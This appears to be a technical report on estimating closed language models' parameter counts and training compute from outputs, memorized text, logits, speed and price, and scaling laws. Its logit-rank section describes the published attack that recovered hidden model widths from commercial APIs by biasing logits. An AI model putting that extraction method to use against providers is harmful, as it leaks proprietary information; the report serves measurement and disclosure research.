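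## Estimating size from outputs, speed and price

An outsider without a model's files can estimate its size if it is running somewhere. Larger models memorize more, so the outsider can test how many obscure facts the model gets right or how accurately it reproduces famous texts. The scores behind the model's next-token probabilities can reveal its width, and its speed and price give some idea of how much computation it needs.

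### Obscure facts

A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can't work out when a particular bridge opened. It has to have stored that fact in its weights. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li uses this to estimate size. Earlier experiments that Li cites suggest that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, specifying it takes about 9 bits, or roughly two to five parameters. A model that knows *F* bits of facts and can store at most *c* bits per parameter must have

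*N* ≥ *F*/*c*

parameters.

This bound is far too weak to be useful on its own, because storing 9 bits for each of the 1,400 questions in Li's test would take only 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The method works because the questions are a small sample of what a model might know. Models tend to learn facts that appear often in their training text before rare ones, so a model that knows many obscure facts probably knows a great many common ones too. Li gave the same test to models of known size to find out how large such a model usually is.

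The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Li set the tiers with six "landmark" models of increasing ability, from the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third doesn't. None of the landmarks can answer the questions in the seventh tier. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh the country where Tadekho Hill is. Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's research area and an example of their work, and a model that gives only the right area gets half a mark. Gemini 3 Flash marks the answers, and the final score *A* is the average over the seven tiers.

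Each tier is good at separating models only within a certain range of sizes. Most models get nearly everything in the first two tiers right, while scores in the fourth rise fastest with size. Because the ranges follow one another, the average rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of size. Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

*A* = 0.242 + 0.159 log<sub>10</sub> *N*

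where *N* is in billions. Solving for size gives

*N* = 10<sup>(*A* − 0.242)/0.159</sup>

The fit has an *R*² of 0.910, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. A model ten times larger scores about 16 points higher, but one twice as large scores less than five points higher. A difference of one percentage point in score therefore changes the estimated size by about 16%.

To measure the error, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval extends from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

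The real uncertainty for closed models is probably larger. Li excluded open models that refused far too often or that post-training had damaged, but nobody would know to exclude a closed model with the same problem. Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. Some errors were large even among the 93 models. The line put NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

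For a mixture-of-experts model, the method estimates total rather than active parameters, because any expert may hold facts, including the many that a given token doesn't pass through. Among the 41 such models in the sample, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%. This probably exaggerates the difference because, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters, between about 10 and 40 billion, which makes a high *R*² harder to get. In the version of the paper they examined, the median error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

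Refusals are a bigger problem, because a model that refuses a question gets no marks for it even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. The formula converts Sonnet 4's overall score of 51.1% into about 49 billion parameters, and 3.7 Sonnet's 72.6% into about 1.1 trillion. The gap is much more likely to come from the change in refusals than from a twentyfold cut in size. The same thing seems to have happened with Claude Opus, whose estimated size falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8.

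Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. The true size can still be smaller, because some models score unusually high for their size, as Nemotron-70B apparently does. Letting a model reason before it answers can also raise its score. The average gain was 2.3 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3, enough to raise the size estimate for the same weights twelvefold.

### How the scoring affects the estimate

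The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, gave much higher figures, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. In that version, a model lost one mark for each wrong answer. The paper stated that a tier's score could be negative, but Li's code replaced negative scores with zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess wrongly more often, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

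Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis without this floor. They also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, such as questions about researchers who share a name with someone else. They estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line fitted the open models less well, with *R*² falling from 0.917 to 0.815. They conclude that the result depends heavily on choices about method, and they don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right.

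Li agreed in a reply to the post, writing that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the results he listed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, floor and calibration models used.

The revised paper leaves out 89 faulty questions and removes the penalty, so scores can't be negative and the floor no longer matters. The new scoring is simpler and easier to check, but the evidence doesn't show that it's the best method. A penalty of a quarter of a mark fits the open models slightly better. Even among the versions in Li's revised paper with an *R*² above 0.9, estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters.

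The choice of penalty can change which of two models seems larger. With no penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of two marks, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, because GPT-4.1 almost always guesses and Opus 4.7 often refuses. Li recommends the method for ranking models as well as for roughly estimating their size, but the rankings seem reliable only between models that refuse about equally often.

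One of Li's findings did hold up when critics checked it: models of a given size haven't become noticeably better at recalling rare facts over time. It is therefore reasonable to fit models from 2023 and 2026 to the same line. That wouldn't work for a reasoning test such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because scores at a given size have risen by about two points a month. Among 30 models with published GPQA scores, size explained 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in Li's.

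This stability may not last. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post expects developers to devote less of their models' capacity to very obscure facts and more to skills learned from synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If that happens, the method will increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

### Famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size by testing how well it remembers famous texts. Almost every large training set probably contains *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, often many times over. If all models have seen these texts about equally often, differences in how well they remember the texts should come mainly from differences in size.

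Nikolić uses 37 such texts. From each, he takes 100 random fragments at each of six lengths between 4 and 24 words, and asks the model for the next word. He words the request in five ways and counts the answer as correct if any of the five replies is right. He also tests the model on four obscure recent works, to see how well it predicts text it probably hasn't memorised. For each of the 37 texts at each length, he calculates the raw accuracy and the accuracy minus the average for the obscure works. These 444 numbers make up the model's accuracy profile, which takes 123,000 queries to measure.

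Principal component analysis then reduces each profile to a single score, *z*. It finds the weighted sum of the 444 numbers that varies most between models. The calculation doesn't use the models' sizes, so *z* is a measure of size only if size is the main reason that the profiles differ. To convert *z* into parameters, Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

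*N* = 41.18 *e*<sup>0.62*z*</sup>

where *N* is again in billions. Increasing *z* by one nearly doubles the estimated size. The fit has an *R*² of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two. This is more accurate than Li's method, but on a much smaller and more uniform set of models.

A second test only ranks two models by size. For each text *j*, it averages the difference in accuracy between the models over the six fragment lengths to get *s<sub>j</sub>*. If neither model is better, each *s<sub>j</sub>* is as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs of the *s<sub>j</sub>* in many combinations, and the *p*-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as large as the real one. It treats each text as a unit because a model trained unusually often on *Hamlet* will do well on *Hamlet* fragments of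 every length.

Nikolić ran this test on all 342 ordered pairs of the 19 models at the usual 5% significance level. When the test indicated that one model was larger, it was right about 91% of the time, and it detected 87% of the cases in which the first model was larger. The 5% level limits only false alarms caused by chance differences in accuracy, not those that occur because a smaller model has memorized the texts better.

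Mixture-of-experts models don't fit the curve, since each prediction uses only some of their parameters. For these models, Nikolić gives a lower bound on the total number of parameters, which is either half the size estimated from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the target significantly outperforms, whichever is greater. The bound was valid for all 16 open models he tried, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. It nearly failed for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters. The estimate from the curve was 302 billion, and the bound was below the true size only because that estimate was halved.

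The bounds were also often far too low. The bound was 111 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion, and 405 billion for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 670 billion. The comparison with dense models cannot give a bound above 405 billion, because the largest dense model in the set is that size.

Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models. It gave lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. He suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger, but equal lower bounds are very weak evidence of equal sizes. MiMo-V2-Pro also had a bound of 111 billion. A lower bound of 111 billion for GPT-5.4 is also consistent with Li's estimate of 1.1 trillion.

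The two methods disagree about some trends. Li's formula implies that Anthropic's small Haiku model shrank from about 78 billion parameters in version 3.5 to 28 billion in version 4.5, while Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion. Refusals probably explain much of this disagreement, because a cautious model is more likely to refuse a question about an obscure person than a request to complete a line of *Hamlet*.

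Nikolić's method works only on models whose reasoning the tester can switch off, which ruled out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models. It will underestimate the size of a model that has forgotten literature after heavy training on code, or one whose developer has deliberately made it forget famous texts. Nikolić supports the assumption of equal exposure by showing that the 37 texts rank similarly in difficulty across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the rankings might be similar simply because some texts are more predictable than others.

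### The rank of the logits

In March 2024, two papers showed that some companies' services were revealing the exact width of their models: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta).

A model's logits are the product *Wh*, where *h* has *d* numbers. Suppose an outsider collects the logits for *n* different prompts and makes each set a column of a matrix *Q*. Then

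*Q* = *WH*

where the columns of *H* are the *n* hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of the matrices in it, so the rank of *Q* is at most *d*. If *d* were 3, for example, every set of logits after the first three would normally be a combination of those three, even if each set contained 100,000 numbers. Once *n* is larger than *d*, the rank of *Q* is almost always exactly *d*.

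Rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the rest, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the singular values of *Q* and looked for the point where they suddenly drop. The singular values show how far the data extend in each independent direction. The researchers tested this method on six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

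Commercial services didn't provide full sets of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to any token's logit. An outsider could add a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was originally likeliest. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the log-probability of a boosted token and *y<sub>R</sub>* that of the original favourite, the difference between their logits is

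*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>R</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>R</sub>* − *B*

Repeating this for other tokens gives their logits relative to *z<sub>R</sub>*, which is enough to find the width. Only somewhat more than *d* tokens are needed, not the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024, at a cost of one dollar, and that babbage had a width of 2,048, at a cost of two dollars. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all the results were correct but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

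Getting from width to size requires more assumptions. In a standard dense model, the four attention matrices in each layer have *d*² parameters each. Two further matrices connect the width to an inner layer four times as wide, which adds 8*d*². With *L* layers, and leaving out the embedding and output matrices, the total is

*N* ≈ 12*Ld*²

For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, this gives 6.4 billion parameters. The number of layers is a guess, however, and 64 layers would give 12.9 billion.

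The formula doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models. From gpt-oss-120b's width and number of layers, it gives 3.6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the real number. Measuring the logits couldn't distinguish that model from the smaller gpt-oss-20b, because both have the same width.

Even the width can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that some designs can have a similar effect unintentionally. If a model passes its information through a narrow nonlinear step before the output matrix, the rank can be higher than the number of dimensions that carry information.

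The method is now mostly of historical interest. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't a complete defence if users can still bias the logits, because they can keep adjusting the bias until a token becomes the most likely one. Carlini and colleagues found this about ten times as expensive. According to Nikolić, most commercial providers no longer exposed full log-probabilities by May 2026. If a developer gives an auditor access to the logits, the auditor could still use the method, but could probably ask the developer for the width instead.

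### Speed and price

A model's speed depends on how much data its hardware has to move. To produce one token for one user, the chips must read every active weight from memory. If they can read *M* bytes per second and each weight takes up *b* bits, a model that writes *s* tokens per second can have at most

*N*<sub>active</sub> ≤ 8*M*/(*bs*)

active parameters. Take an invented model that writes 80 tokens per second on hardware with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. With 8-bit weights, it can have up to 100 billion active parameters. With 4-bit weights the limit would be 200 billion, and if the hardware were also twice as fast it would be 400 billion. An outsider usually knows neither of these things.

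A model's speed also depends on how the provider runs it. Providers normally batch many users' requests, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. This lowers the cost but can slow down each reply, which makes the model look larger than it is. Speculative decoding speeds up replies, which makes the model look smaller. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, so the large model can produce more than one token each time the chips read its weights.

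Batching also makes it harder to distinguish active from total parameters. If each token in gpt-oss-120b chose its 4 experts out of 128 independently and at random, a batch of *n* tokens would use, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − 4/128)<sup>*n*</sup> of the experts in a layer. This is 3% for one token but 87% for 64, so with the larger batch the chips would have to read most of the model.

Price provides another estimate. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. If the provider charges *P* dollars per token, keeps a share *m* of that as margin, and pays *C* dollars an hour for a chip that does *R* useful operations per second, then

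*N*<sub>active</sub> ≈ 1,800 *P*(1 − *m*)*R*/*C*

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and pays $3 an hour for chips that each do 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. A margin of 50% would imply 300 billion active parameters, and a margin of 80% only 120 billion. If the company were selling below cost to win customers, an estimate that assumed a profit would be too low.

The research organisation Epoch AI is known for estimates of this kind, which people in the field call inference economics. According to Li, the method's acknowledged uncertainty is at least a factor of two, because the hardware, batching, numerical precision and software are unknown. Nikolić considers such estimates unreliable because they depend so heavily on assumptions about hardware and pricing. They are probably more useful for comparing two models from the same provider, where many of the unknowns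 are the same.

Speed is also the only one of these clues that might be preserved in a log. In the invented case, timestamps could show how fast the agent's model wrote. If the model was running on the rented server, the investigators would know the hardware and could get the precision from the two weight files. They could then put a fairly good upper limit on the number of active parameters.

### Comparing the methods

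| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Error | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | About 1,300 ordinary queries | Total parameters | Median factor of 1.48, 90% interval of about threefold either way | Too low for models that refuse, too high for some that guess |
| Famous texts | 123,000 queries with reasoning switched off | Lower bound on total parameters | Within twofold for 19 dense models; bounds at 11–86% of true size for 16 mixture-of-experts models | Too low, especially for mixture-of-experts models |
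| Logit rank | Log-probabilities or control over logit bias | Width | At most one for five of six open models | Size far too low if a mixture of experts is taken for a dense model |
| Speed and price | Timings or a price list | Mainly active parameters | Twofold or more | Either way, depending on hardware, batching and margin |

Different methods give very different sizes for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A width of 4,096 implies 6.4 billion parameters if the model is dense and has 32 layers. Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion, with a lower bound of 9 billion. The model scored 62.2% on Li's test, which corresponds to about 245 billion, or 77 billion at the bottom of the 90% interval. OpenAI has updated the model over the years, so the researchers may have tested different versions.

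If they did, a dense model is hard to reconcile with Li's result, because at a width of 4,096 it would need almost 400 layers to reach even 77 billion parameters. A mixture of experts could be that large at the same width. Li's estimate may also be much too high, since scoring without a penalty favours models that guess freely. Averaging the three figures would be a mistake, because they assume incompatible designs. The architecture is the first thing to settle, and a leaked configuration file would do that better than any number of queries.

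## From size and training compute to expected performance

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability, because one may have trained on far more text, on better text or with newer methods. Estimators therefore usually convert size into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and then look at how well models trained with that much compute tend to perform. Fragments often contain enough information to estimate compute reasonably well. Predicting scores from compute is less reliable, and it has become harder since developers began to rely more on post-training and on having models reason at length when they are used.

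### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, counting the operations that training required and working out how many the hardware could have done.

To process one token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about another four. With *N* active parameters and *D* training tokens, including repeats, the total is

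*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Training gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.13 billion active parameters, takes about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per trillion tokens. Using all 116.8 billion parameters by mistake would give a figure 23 times too high. Weight files provide the parameter count but not the number of training tokens, which has to come from a document, a training log or a guess based on similar models.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips *n*, their peak speed *p*, the share of that speed they achieve *u* (the utilisation) and the training time *t*:

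*C* = *nput*

Suppose a leaked plan mentions 20,000 chips running for 90 days, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 35% utilisation, this gives

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Alternative values | Training compute (× 10<sup>25</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
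| Number of chips | 10,000 or 40,000 | 2.7 or 10.9 |
| Peak speed | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, as with lower-precision arithmetic | 10.9 |
| Utilisation | 30% or 50% | 4.7 or 7.8 |
| Duration | 60 or 120 days | 3.6 or 7.3 |

If the chip count and peak speed are each uncertain by a factor of two, the duration by a factor of 1.5 and the utilisation by a factor of 1.3, the training compute estimate is uncertain by about a factor of three, provided the errors are independent.

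Utilisation is the input that outsiders most often have to assume. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. Assuming a value adds little error, since Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs. Not knowing the numerical precision can add more. The developers of MedBERT, an early medical language model, reported a week of training on one chip but not the precision used, which could change the compute estimate fourfold.

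An estimate that assumes a company used all its chips for one training run could be far too high. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

An estimator who can use both methods should compare their results. If the model in the example has 200 billion active parameters, 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be enough to train it on 45 trillion tokens. If a document gives a figure of five trillion, either the document contains an error or the chips spent most of their time on other work.

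Epoch AI labels its estimates by the width of their 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and duration.

When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the model's scores. Using that estimate to predict the same scores would be circular, and Epoch AI recommends excluding such estimates from any study of how compute relates to performance.

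A rough compute estimate can be enough to tell whether a model crosses a legal threshold. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The example would still exceed this if the true figure were a third of the estimate, but not if it were a tenth. The threshold does not measure ability, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

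### From compute to loss

The best-established regularities connect compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. As *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) explains, scaling laws, including those of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), relate loss to compute, model size and the amount of training text. A common form is

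*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

where *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term. The improvement from each further tenfold increase is therefore smaller than the last.

Models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks, but the strength of this relationship depends on the text used to measure loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that training runs of different sizes, with several ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve of loss against benchmark performance. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model, ranking models by loss on held-out training documents agreed only 42% with ranking them by average benchmark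 score. Agreement rose to between 87% and 94% when the developers measured loss on texts chosen for their relevance to the benchmarks.

A developer can choose such texts and measure progress throughout its own training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes fitting a curve to measurements from early in a run and extending it to about four times as much compute. An outsider with a few weight files has no series of earlier versions to fit a curve to, and has to rely on other developers' models.

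### Putting models on one scale

Benchmark scores are awkward for this purpose because they stop at 0% and 100%. A large increase in compute can leave a very hard test at zero and a very easy one near its maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite earlier work by Owen (2024) for the finding that scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute grows. They use that shape to combine many tests into one scale. If model *m* has ability θ<sub>*m*</sub> and benchmark *b* has difficulty δ<sub>*b*</sub>, then

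score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a<sub>b</sub>*(θ<sub>*m*</sub> − δ<sub>*b*</sub>)])

where *a<sub>b</sub>* controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a<sub>b</sub>* is 1, a model one unit more able than that scores 73%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units and newer data. On the original scale, GPT-4 has an ability (θ) of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. To make these numbers easier to interpret, the researchers related them to METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The conversion, exp(3.69θ − 4.58) minutes, gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5.

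The fit uses no information about compute, so the researchers could then check how the two are related. They found that ability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

θ = *k* ln *C* + *b*

They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A threefold error in compute shifts the estimate by only 0.18 units.

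The constant *b* covers everything else, including the quality of the data and methods, and differs between developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) had already found from about 100 public models that a simple law could describe many model families if each family had its own efficiency in turning compute into ability. An estimator who knows the compute but not the developer has to guess that efficiency.

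*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a common trend to models from several companies and tested it on a company left out of the fit. The average prediction error was 9.2%, ranging from 6.5% for OpenAI to 12.4% for Anthropic. Performance on individual skills can differ more from a general trend. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern.

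An estimator who wants a cautious upper figure can fit a curve to the best results rather than the average ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this with quantile regression. To find the level that 95% of models stay below, for example, the method penalises a score above the curve 19 times as heavily as one equally far below it. The curve estimates what good post-training can achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. A developer whose methods are rare or absent in the data could still exceed this estimate.

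### Why the training date matters

Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Ho and colleagues estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 for leading models, which gives a factor of about six.

The estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because *k* is uncertain. The value from Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain, and the value from Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. But with any of the three values of *k*, a year's progress adds more ability than tripling the compute does.

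Other estimates vary just as widely. A 2024 study by Ho and others, covering 2012 to 2023, found a threefold yearly gain in pre-training efficiency. The highest recent figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels of ability, the post fits a line over time to the compute used by models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope implies a 16-fold yearly gain, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold.

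These slopes are very unstable. The compute needed for one level of ability fell only twofold a year, while the compute needed for the level just below it fell about 30,000-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had raised the average. The post's author removed both and got an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other objections seem stronger. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models do well partly by using more computation for each answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Still, the critic agreed that threefold was too low. The author forecast twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

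The post measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. Once one model has reached that level, later developers can learn from it or train on its outputs, so catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate is more relevant to an investigator with a small unidentified model, because such a model is more likely to match an earlier model's ability with less compute than to advance the frontier.

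The next table converts uncertainty about the training date into an equivalent uncertainty about compute.

| Assumed yearly gain | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 16-fold | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 60-fold | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 |

If the number of training tokens is fixed, a threefold error in active parameters causes a threefold error in compute. If the yearly gain is sixfold, an error of just over seven months in the date matters as much.

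The largest figures in the table are hard to believe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that even a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Better data may explain much of the gain, and so may distillation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of that model's training compute.

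Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind most current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so a single yearly rate can't fit every scale equally well. Epoch AI's author guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.

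### Capability per parameter

Some researchers measure the same progress per parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced capability density, which compares a model's actual size with the size that a reference model would need to perform equally well:

ρ = *N*<sub>reference</sub> / *N*<sub>actual</sub>

A seven-billion-parameter model that performs like a reference model with 70 billion has a density of 10. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months in a fit to 29 open base models. Li gives 3.5 months, which would be an almost elevenfold increase a year.

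The law describes the best density at each date, so a typical model's density will be lower. The law also depends on the benchmarks used to compare models, and *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet accurately measure a model's absolute ability.

Extending the trend over several years gives implausible results. Li illustrates the claim with a seven-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, only a tenfold gain. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years would give a gain of about 1,250-fold, enough for the small model to match one with almost nine trillion parameters.

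Factual recall doesn't follow the trend. Among 100 open models with known release dates, scores on Li's test of obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li calculates that if recall followed the trend, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month for models of the same size. His explanation is that training can find more compact ways to reason or follow instructions, but not to store arbitrary facts.

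A small recent model may match a much larger old one at reasoning but be much worse at recalling facts. This gap may matter little if the scaffold lets the model search the web.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at use

For several generations, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> pre-training operations to continue the pattern. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although the exact figures are uncertain.

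Ho and colleagues' formula would not have predicted how good GPT-5 was. GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5, so their efficiency trend would add about 0.15 units to GPT-4.5's ability of 2.09. If GPT-5 used no more compute than GPT-4.5, the formula would predict an ability of at most 2.24. The measured ability was 2.65. For compute alone to explain the whole difference between the two models, GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times as much as GPT-4.5.

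Epoch AI attributes the result mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then allowed developers to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. An estimator who looked only at total compute would see about a ninth as much and expect much worse performance.

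tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as would be expected from its extra pre-training compute, so pre-training had not stopped working. The relation between compute and ability can hold among models with similar post-training but fail badly when post-training changes.

Post-training compute is also harder to estimate. Developers rarely publish it, and counting only the tokens used to update the weights leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts. If a large model wrote training material for a small one, it's unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI expected post-training to become a substantial share of total compute, which would require developers to increase the total again. That could restore some of the old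 relationship between compute and performance, but only if outsiders can find out how much compute went into each stage.

The amount of computation a model uses when it runs can change its performance without further training. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares GPT-5.4 at its standard setting and at one with much more computation. At the higher setting, the same weights gained 7.8 percentage points relative to the common trend. A commenter on MIRI's post gives a similar example, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a widely used index with reasoning and 41 without it. Someone who knew only a model's parameter count and training compute could not tell which setting an operator had used.

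### What an estimator can still use

An estimator who knows a model's size, training date and developer can roughly estimate its performance. The best comparison is with models of similar total and active parameter counts that the same developer released within a few months of it, tested with similar reasoning budgets. Their scores give a range, which should be wider if the unknown model's post-training may differ. A formula fitted to models from many companies and years is a poor substitute, but it can help identify wildly implausible claims.

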